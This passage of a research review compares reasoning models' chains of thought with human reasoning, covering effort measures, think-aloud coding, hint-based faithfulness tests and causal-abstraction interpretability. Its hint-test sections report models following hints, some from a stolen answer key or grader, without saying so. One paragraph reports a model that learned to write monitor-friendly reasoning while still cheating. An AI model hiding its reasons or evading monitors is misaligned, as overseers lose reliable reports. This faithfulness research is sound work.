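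The reply is reasonable. Arthur cites a study in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as a chain of thought on some tasks, so the number of tokens can matter even when their content doesn't. But the length of a chain only shows how much computation the model had available, and the model may not have used all of it on the problem.

Hu's letter draws on *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether reasoning chains get longer as problems get harder, using problems whose difficulty is known exactly. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of steps A* takes to solve it.

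On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its chains roughly followed the number of A* steps. On one type of maze with a different structure, the relationship disappeared. The model did worst on 100 grids with no walls, where it only had to move to the goal. It solved five of them, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that chain length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data.

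This is a real possibility for the larger models too, since sums and syllogisms are common in the text they learn from. But Palod and colleagues' model learned only by imitating records of searches, and it couldn't solve most of the unfamiliar problems. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning could teach a model to adjust its chains to a problem's difficulty.

### Matching profiles without a shared mechanism

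Marin Dujmović makes the most general objection in a letter comparing a bird with a car. Both would take longer over a longer journey, so their travel times would correlate closely, but nobody would conclude that a car flaps its wings. In Hu and Wang's summary, correlated behaviour doesn't justify concluding that two systems share an algorithm.

De Varda and colleagues accept that the match doesn't establish a shared algorithm, but in their reply they argue that it is still worth explaining in terms of how a system should rationally allocate effort. A system that has to balance accuracy against the amount of computation it uses should compute more on problems that need more work. People and reasoning models both face this trade-off, so they could divide their effort among problems in similar ways while taking quite different steps to solve them.

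This defence replaces strong equivalence with a weaker claim that still rules out some procedures. Block's lookup table, for instance, needn't take longer over a hard question than an easy one. But the weaker claim can't distinguish among procedures that all need more steps for harder problems, as most plausible ones do. It is also more modest than the MIT News statement that the match shows "one way in which reasoning models are thinking like humans".

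Better evidence would come from problems that are hard for people because of how people solve them. Adding 27 and 48 requires carrying a one, while adding 21 and 48 doesn't. Carrying is extra work for someone who adds in columns, but not for someone who remembers both answers. If a model also writes more when a sum involves carrying, it resembles people in a more specific way than just spending longer on hard problems.

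### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang ran this test in a May 2026 follow-up. They gave six of the original tasks to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which users can set to low, medium or high effort. If the match with people depended on how much the models wrote, it should change with the setting.

The cross-task correlation was nearly the same at low (0.893), medium (0.887) and high (0.892) effort. Within-task correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but each task's correlation changed little across the three settings. Hu and Wang conclude that the models acquire their human-like distribution of effort during training.

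But the effort setting had hardly changed the length of the chains either. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost as much at low effort as at high. Hu and Wang say that a stable match would be uninformative if the manipulation failed, and on arithmetic it clearly did. They interpret the setting as a cap on length that these problems seldom reach. They may be right, but then the experiment did not test how the match changes with the amount of reasoning.

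Other models respond much more strongly to the effort setting. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort raised the cost of its reasoning nearly 30-fold, and moving it to medium raised it about 100-fold. A fairer test would repeat the experiment with a model like this, or with problems hard enough for the setting to matter in GPT-OSS.

The arithmetic results are more useful. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the version that people find harder. These were the same 16 comparisons run at three effort settings, and the chains were nearly identical at each, so the repeats add little evidence. Some of the differences were too small to be reliable, and three numbers take more tokens to write out than two regardless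 of difficulty.

Carrying avoids this last problem because sums with and without it can be equally long. People took reliably longer on sums with carrying when the sums were written in digits (p = 0.007), but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for carrying in digits at all three settings, while the smaller model didn't reproduce the pattern as well. GPT-OSS-120B's result is some evidence against the idea that token counts only reflect learned wordiness, although it is one effect in one model.

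### Copying a reasoning model's chains

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn human-like effort by imitation. Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, training a "student" model to reproduce the reasoning chains of a larger "teacher". The study's title includes a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.

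The study compared DeepSeek-R1 with six models distilled from it, and with six ordinary models from the same families, which served as a baseline for the distilled models.

| Models | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's response times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Baseline models | 85.7% | 0.53 |
| Students | 90.0% | 0.34 |

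The students solved more problems than the baseline models, but their effort matched people's less closely. Their chains were about as long as R1's overall, but they weren't long on the same problems. After adjusting for differences between tasks, a student's token counts correlated with R1's at only 0.32. So a model can imitate the appearance of human-like reasoning, and even become more accurate, while its effort becomes less human-like.

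Hu and colleagues explain the drop by saying that students multiply the length of their chains by about 2.44 whatever the problem. This can't be right as an explanation, because they calculate the correlation from logarithms:

log(2.44 × tokens) = log(2.44) + log(tokens)

If every token count had simply been multiplied by 2.44, the students' correlation would have stayed at 0.53, because this adds the same amount to every logarithm. It fell to 0.34, so they must have lengthened some chains much more than others. The 2.44 figure compares whole models on their average tokens per correct answer, so it doesn't show how the increase varied between problems.

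They also conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning, not imitation. The table only partly supports this. The ordinary models had correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 when prompted to think step by step, so most of R1's match with people was there without the special training. The results do show that training on another model's reasoning chains can damage that match.

### Removing the effect of item length

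Arthur's September 2026 study used abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The participant chooses whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better answer. A syllogism's form can indicate how hard it is, so a model could learn to write more for certain forms. Arthur argues that these stories contain no such cue to their difficulty.

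The study had 160 items and 120 participants, each of whom answered 40 items. The items ranged from 19 to 70 words, and length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. This is unsurprising, since longer items take longer to read. At four words a second, reading the shortest item would take about 5 seconds and the longest about 17, before any reasoning began.

A model doesn't write tokens while it reads, but it often repeats parts of the problem in its chain, so longer items may produce longer chains. Token counts and response times could then match because both follow the length of the text. Partial correlation removes this effect:

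partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

Suppose item length has a correlation of 0.67 with both the model's token count and people's response time. If length were the only link between tokens and time, their correlation would be 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45, which many researchers would report as a respectable match. The partial correlation, which controls for length, would be 0. If the correlation between tokens and time were 0.57, the partial correlation would be (0.57 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.22.

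Correcting for length could also remove too much. A longer story may contain more facts to reconcile, so some of the extra time it takes may be spent reasoning. The partial correlation is therefore a cautious estimate.

All eight models still correlated reliably with people after the correction. Arthur also ran three of them 10 or 25 times with some randomness in their word choices and averaged the token counts, much as psychologists average response times over many people.

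| Model | Partial correlation, one run | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 | |

So item length doesn't explain the whole match, at least on this task. By Arthur's estimate, the best model accounted for 35% of the variation in response times that any model could be expected to explain. The models also tended to get the same items wrong as people did. People were right on 82.5% of their attempts at items that R1 got right, but only 47.8% at those it got wrong.

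DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correlation, but its difference from R1 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). As in the distillation study, it is unclear how much of the match comes from training a model to reason and how much comes from having any model write out its steps.

The match was weaker in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), where people and models judged how likely something was. The correlation between chain length and response time was at most 0.25. The length of Gemini 3's chains correlated more strongly, at 0.50, with how much people's answers varied. People often take longer on questions they disagree about, but they can also disagree while each answering quickly and confidently. A long chain may therefore indicate that a question has several defensible answers, even if nobody has to think hard about it.

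## Comparing written reasoning with human thinking aloud

The length of a chain of thought is only a rough sign of effort, but its content might show the steps of the reasoning. The closest human equivalent is a recording of someone talking while they solve a problem. Researchers can sort the steps in both by type and compare them, although neither record is certain to show how the answer was reached.

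### What people can report

In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever goes through their minds as they work, without trying to explain it. Suppose a doctor choosing between the patients (10, 1) and (5, 6) says "ten against five, that's a big gap, the first one". This suggests the doctor is following rule B, because they never mention the waiting times. A doctor following rule A would probably say something about the totals.

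K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the rationale for the think-aloud method in 1980. They argued that people can put into words whatever they are currently attending to, and that doing so may slow them down but shouldn't change the steps they take. Steps that people have practised until they can do them without attention will be missing from the recording.

Three years earlier, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had given reasons to distrust what people say about their own minds. In one of their experiments, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

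In a 2005 choice-blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

Both findings concern explanations people gave for their choices afterwards. Ericsson and Simon replied that people have to guess when asked about something they never attended to. People thinking aloud only have to report their thoughts, not explain what caused their choice, but their reports can still leave out a cause. A shopper could accurately report admiring the texture of the last pair without knowing that its position had made it seem better.

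### Turning speech into data

Coding recordings by hand takes so long that traditional studies had only a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Software transcribed the speech, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point in the graph is a set of available numbers, and each line is an operation the person considered.

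A person given the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 might say "five plus three is eight, minus two is six, times four". The graph would run from {2, 3, 4, 5} to {2, 4, 8}, then to {4, 6} and {24}. If the person instead started by noticing that 4 × 6 is 24 and then looked for a way to make 6, the graph would include a line running backwards from 24.

About a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. After all exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained. People solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others. The graphs show that 47% of those who got the division problems wrong never tried dividing. Some may have considered it silently, but many seem to have overlooked division rather than done it badly, a distinction that an accuracy score couldn't have shown.

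Claude's graphs matched those of two human coders less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other, so details of individual graphs may be wrong. However, Claude took under two hours and cost $74, while hand coding would have taken about 816 hours.

Another 60 people played without being told to think aloud, which made it possible to test Ericsson and Simon's claim. Thinking aloud slowed people from an average of 118 seconds to 125. It may also have lowered accuracy from 53% to 49% (p = 0.067), but the same problems were hard for both groups. Thinking aloud therefore seems to leave the reasoning process mostly unchanged, although subtler changes could go undetected with a control group this small.

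Speech may also help researchers choose between models that fit the same choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used GeCCo, the system that writes cognitive models as code, in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. They gave it 72 people's choices between risky options, either alone or with transcripts of what the people had said. When GeCCo had the transcripts, its best models were better on average at predicting the same people's other choices (p = 0.001), though predictions improved for only 60% of participants.

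For 69.4% of participants, the best model also belonged to a different class. Many models that calculated a value for each option and compared the two directly were replaced by models that first transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

The class changed for 69.4% of people, which is close to the 67% expected if the three main classes were equally common and the two searches' results were independent. A better baseline would be how often the class changes when GeCCo searches twice with the same data, but the paper doesn't report this. The improvement in prediction is stronger evidence than the 69.4% that speech adds information about how people choose.

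### Coding people and models in the same way

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared people's speech with models' written reasoning, using 28 "cognitive elements" drawn from psychology research. Some are properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence, and some are ways of organising information, such as by cause and effect. Others are operations, such as checking a step or working backwards, or ways of controlling one's own thinking, such as setting goals. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).

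The whole collection contains about 192,000 model texts, but the direct comparison with people uses only 30 problems. It consists of 1,346 human recordings and 450 texts from 15 models. Because longer texts have room for more elements, Li and colleagues adjusted each score for length:

adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words)

The median text had 368 words, so a score of 2 doesn't change at that length. It falls to 1.92 at 475 words, the median for models.

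Every element that people used also appeared in the models' texts, and 25 of the 28 scored higher there. One of the three exceptions, organising information by location, was very rare in both groups (0.05 for people and 0.03 for models). The other two were kinds of self-monitoring that were more frequent in people:

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Context awareness (responding to one's situation and to other people) | 0.62 | 0.51 |
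| Self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge and ability) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| For comparison: putting steps in order | 1.09 | 1.82 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models pack the elements more densely than people do, but this depends on how the scores are adjusted for length. The 28 adjusted scores add up to about 18 for people and 26 for models, roughly 1.5 times as much. The models' texts were also about 1.5 times as long, with a median of 475 words against 326, so counting elements per word would remove most of the difference. The logarithmic adjustment they used is still reasonable, since scores can't exceed 2 and each doubling in length adds a similar amount.

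Li and colleagues acknowledge, citing Ericsson and Simon, that people also leave practised steps unsaid. That would lower people's scores on most elements, so the researchers consider the two self-monitoring exceptions more notable. But the subject matter could partly explain these exceptions. One problem asks why your close friend takes a day or two to answer your messages. A participant talked about feeling hurt, while the model Olmo-3-7B analysed the situation "the user described". People have friends, so we should expect them to refer to themselves more often.

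Logical coherence differs more between right and wrong answers in people than in models. People averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while the difference for models was only 0.18. People tend to sound confused when they are lost, but a model's text reads smoothly whether its answer is right or wrong. On problems with no clear procedure or answer, self-awareness also rose in people and fell in models.

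Results like these depend on the coding scheme. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) used a language model to sort the steps in models' reasoning into six levels of thinking that educators use. Their scheme treats repeating a question word for word as remembering and paraphrasing it as understanding, while another scheme counts both as reading. The language model's labels closely matched those of two human coders, with a kappa of about 0.92. But high agreement only shows that coders understand a sentence the same way. If a model writes "let me double-check", every coder can label it as checking, whether or not the model checked anything.

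Models also have trouble reproducing the untidiness of human speech when asked to. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026), GPT-4.1 had to continue the think-aloud speech of ten chemistry students as a novice would. After a remark as short as "Two atoms", it set out a complete solution. Across 630 remarks, its continuations followed on from the previous remark much more closely than the students' own did, and giving it more information about the problem widened the gap. It also gave students, on average, a 69% to 83% chance of getting the next step right, when they succeeded about 36% of the time.

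This experiment tested how well GPT-4.1 imitates a novice, so it reveals little about how the model solves chemistry problems itself. But it suggests that prompting a model to think like a student is a poor substitute for recording students.

### The hint test

Coding shows which steps a model wrote down, but not whether those steps produced the answer. The most common check is the hint test, which resembles the stocking experiment. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

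1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the text acknowledges it in 12 of those cases, the model scores 12/30, or 40%. The other 18 texts give other reasons for the new answer.

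*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

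Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. The overall rate was 69.7%, with scores ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Young scored the texts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any text that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to three other models.

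| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by key phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag in the question gives it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

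The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the opinion as the reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% when Claude was the judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, updates to the model and a different judging standard. The higher 2026 scores are therefore poor evidence that models have become more open about their reasons.

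Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Each hint had 5,976 chances to change an answer, and the weakest, moving the hinted option to the top of the list, came with only 186 switches. If about 186 switches would have happened under any hint, they would make up 29% of the cases for the "you chose this before" hint but only 6% for the stolen answer key. A model can't be faulted for leaving out a hint that had no effect, so the rate in the first row is probably too low.

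People who read only a model's final answer would also miss most of the acknowledgements in its chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Evidence on the leading commercial models is less complete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such results systematically in its safety framework reports.

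### Leaving something out

A text can omit a cause and still describe part of the computation correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the texts failed. When they replaced the failed texts with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one setting. In those cases, the text had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

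They also sampled many texts for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign of incompleteness, since the model can mention the hint but doesn't always do so. But this measure can be high even when most texts omit the hint. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%, yet someone who read only one text would see no mention of it 87% of the time. For hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

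A model can also make the opposite error and mention a hint it didn't use. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an attempt to make models mention hints more often by adjusting their internal activity. In Gemma-3-12B, mentions rose from 47% to 54% while use of the hint stayed at about 70%. Mentions can therefore rise without a matching rise in use, so training a model to mention every hint wouldn't guarantee a more faithful text.

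### When a model needs the text

Barez and colleagues argue more broadly against treating a chain of thought as an explanation. They require that the answer depend on the written steps and that the text include every important cause. Models can fail these conditions without any hint. For example, a model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, use the correct length of 13. Deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144 didn't stop a model from answering 12. Another model described adding two numbers by carrying, although its internal activity showed a different method.

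They think this is partly inevitable, since a network does many things in parallel while its text can describe only one thing at a time. The network may also have several routes to the same answer. Yet many papers rely on the text as a true account of the model's computation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it put 21.7% in this group. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 were in it.

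The main reply, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without written reasoning. A language model can do only a limited number of successive calculations before producing each token. If a problem requires fifty operations, each on the result of the last, the model may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so changing one of the written results should change the answer. This also makes the text useful for monitoring, since a complicated plan is harder to hide if the model has to write it out.

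This reply is convincing for hard problems, but meaningless filler tokens can also help, so a model may need to write something without needing those particular words. Tests that edit the text have a problem similar to the grey holes in deletion tests. The edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may react to that oddness rather than to the missing step.

The reply also helps least in many comparisons with people. Researchers tend to choose problems that ordinary participants can solve in a few minutes, and capable models can often solve these without writing much, as Vankov and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-120B. On such tasks, the model's text may have little to do with its answer.

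### Comparing two imperfect reports

People give unfaithful explanations too, but Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect more of models because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in ways they can't inspect a person's thoughts. Training can also make a model's written reasoning stop matching its behaviour, and think-aloud participants receive no training quite like this. In one experiment Barez and colleagues cite, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and it learned to write such reasoning while still cheating.

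People and models report their reasoning differently, so comparing transcripts of people thinking aloud with a model's written reasoning measures reporting habits as well as reasoning procedures. Suppose people and a model each check their answers on 60 of 100 problems. People mention only half of their checks, because a quick check takes little attention. The model mentions all 60 of its checks and also writes "let me check" on 20 other problems where it checks nothing. Researchers coding the texts would count 30 checks for people and 80 for the model, although both checked equally often.

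Similar texts aren't reliable evidence of similar reasoning either. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, including worked solutions, so they could write human-sounding steps however they computed the answer. We would expect models to show nearly every element of human reasoning, as has been found, whether or not they reason the way people do.

Giving people the hint test too could make the comparison fairer. A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people who think aloud mention a professor's opinion that changed their answer. The stocking experiment suggests that people would often miss subtle influences, but they would probably notice a professor's opinion. Their score would be a human benchmark for models, as agreement between people is for other measures.

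Coded texts are most useful as a source of predictions to test in other ways. If people fail problems in the Game of 24 because they overlook division, reminding them that they can divide should help. For models, Li and colleagues suggest changing the result of a written check and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use the check to reach its answer, even if the check reads like something a person would say.

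## Testing for a shared algorithm by changing a model's internal activity

Editing a model's written reasoning shows whether its answer depends on the text, but the most direct test of whether the model follows a particular procedure is to edit the activity inside the network. Two systems may represent the same information but use it differently. If researchers change that information inside the model and its answer changes as it would under the procedure, the information probably has the same role in the model as in the procedure.

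The test takes four steps:

1. Write down the procedure that people may use, including its intermediate results.
2. Find where the model might hold one of those results.
3. Run the model on two inputs, and copy the activity at that place from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the procedure would give after the same swap.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the standard version of this test, called causal abstraction. Their paper *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents it as a way to find out how a network actually reaches its answers.

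### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a model can add three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes x + y and then adds z. The researcher runs the model on 1, 2, 3, but replaces the activity that supposedly holds x + y with the activity from a run on 4, 5, 6, where x + y is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If it still answers 6, the swap made no difference to the answer. If it answers 15, the sum of 4, 5 and 6, the swap probably carried over the whole second problem.

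An answer of 12 would support the idea that the model adds two of the numbers first, but it wouldn't show which two. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so swapping the sum of any pair adds 6. A second input of 4, 6, 9 separates the possibilities:

| What the activity holds | Answer after swapping from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after swapping from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
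| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same output. If they agree on 170 of 200 swaps, the score is 85%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the procedure describes the network exactly, and a lower score means it does so approximately.

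That score also needs a baseline. If the intermediate result is a yes or no, such as whether to carry a one, about half of all random pairs of sums will share the same value. For those pairs, the swap should not change the answer if the model follows the procedure, so swapping activity that has no effect on the answer would still score about 50%.

### Searching for the right place

A network may spread a single result over several units, so swapping one unit at a time may not isolate it. Suppose one unit's activity is (x + y) + 2z and another's is 2(x + y) − z. When x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3, the activities are 9 and 3. When they are 4, 5 and 6, the activities are 21 and 12. Neither unit holds x + y alone, but the first plus twice the second always equals 5(x + y). If a researcher runs the first input, replaces only this combination with its value from the second input, and leaves z unchanged,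 both activities become 15. The units would have the same activities if x + y were 9 and z were 3, so the rest of the network outputs 12.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such combinations automatically. It treats a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and looks for a rotation of the axes that puts the intermediate result on its own axis. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation and gradually adjusts it over many swaps so that the network's answers match the procedure's. The network's weights don't change. Researchers then calculate the score on swaps that the search didn't use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model.

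### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Alignment search can only test a procedure that somebody has already proposed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the network instead. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a more readable network to imitate part of the model. This replacement has 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers trace which features led to an answer, then check the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

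Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. The trace suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step, though a shortcut operated alongside it.

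The trace for 36 + 59 showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum at roughly 92. The other took the last digits, 6 and 9, and looked up the last digit of their sum, 5. Together these gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens.

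They also swapped features on the last-digit path. Haiku used the same features to predict the year in a journal citation, where it had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, so these features help set the last digit.

However, schoolbook carrying also predicts 1998, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one. A more informative swap in 36 + 59 would use last digits that don't carry, such as 1 and 1. A model that carries would then add only 3 and 5 in the tens column and answer 82. A model that combines the last digit with an estimate of 92 would answer 92. The citation swap shows that the last-digit path matters, but the evidence that Haiku doesn't carry comes from the trace.

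### What a comparison with human addition would need

Haiku's method differs from the one in school textbooks, but this doesn't show that it differs from what people do. Someone adding 36 and 59 mentally might carry, add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or add 80 and 15. A few people may estimate the total and fix the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people, like Haiku, have memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. They describe the rest of Haiku's strategy as a bit different from standard human algorithms, but they compare it with a standard method rather than with measurements of how people add.

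For a proper comparison, researchers would first need to establish which strategy each person used on each sum. Mistakes, response times and what people say aloud could help. For example, someone who forgets to carry would answer 85, and would make this kind of mistake only on sums that need carrying, while someone who misjudges an estimate could be 10 too high or 10 too low on any sum. Researchers could then compare the model with each group separately, because an average over people who use different strategies may describe none of them. A network may also mix procedures, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes describing one network with a combination of causal models.

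Even then, the evidence about people would be weaker, because nobody can copy the carried 1 from one sum into a person's brain during another. The closest equivalent is perhaps designing pictures that drive a monkey's neuron to a chosen firing rate, but a firing rate isn't an intermediate result in a sum.

Experimenters can instead interfere from outside. For example, they could ask a person to add 36 and 59, wait until the person has added the last digits, show "12" on a screen as the running total instead of 15, and see whether the person finishes with 92. This resembles a swap, and the choice-blindness experiment did something similar with photographs. But the person might notice the change, and seeing a number on a screen could lead them to use a strategy they wouldn't otherwise use.

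For more complicated abilities, researchers may not have a human procedure to test. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) writes that until recently cognitive science offered remarkably few detailed mechanisms for flexible reasoning, creativity or open-ended language. A vague theory of how people reason doesn't predict what should happen after a swap.

### Belief bias and planning

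Syllogisms are a better candidate, because psychologists have studied them for decades. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues described belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but people are more likely to reject it because its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but people are more likely to accept it because its conclusion is true.

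Researchers have also found evidence of the same bias inside models. A 2025 study by Kim, Valentino and Freitas found that belief biases contaminate the mechanisms language models use for syllogisms, according to *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025). *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports the effect in models' representations.

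Belief bias is an effect, though, and more than one procedure could produce it. A person might accept any believable conclusion and check the logic only when the conclusion seems wrong. Or they might always weigh the logic and the believability together. Swaps could tell which of these a model does. Suppose a researcher takes syllogisms with believable conclusions and swaps in the activity that represents an unbelievable one:

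| Syllogism | If the model checks the logic only of unbelievable conclusions | If the model weighs logic and belief together |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | It still accepts the argument | It becomes less likely to accept |
| Invalid | It switches to rejecting the argument | It becomes less likely to accept |

Valid syllogisms are the informative ones for this test. Finding belief bias in a model's internal activity is a step towards the test, but it doesn't show that the model and people are biased for the same reason.

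Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhyme comes closer to distinguishing between two procedures. The model Haiku wrote a couplet in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". It could have chosen the rhyme before writing the second line, or improvised the line and looked for a rhyme at the end, as the researchers expected. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features affected the likely final word only when the researchers did so at the line break.

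So Haiku chose a rhyme in advance, at least in this poem. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined, and the tool may have missed them in the others. At a coarse level of description, a poet who picks a rhyme and writes towards it does the same thing. The experiment doesn't show whether people and Haiku choose the rhyme, or build the line around it, in similar ways.

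### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

A high score in alignment search can be misleading if the map from the network's activity to the procedure's intermediate results is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. The most important are that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.

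If a layer's activity identifies the input exactly, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer after any swap and set the activity to a pattern that produces it. The map then supplies the answers, much like the lookup table in Block's conversation machine, so the network could score 100% while following a procedure quite different from the algorithm.

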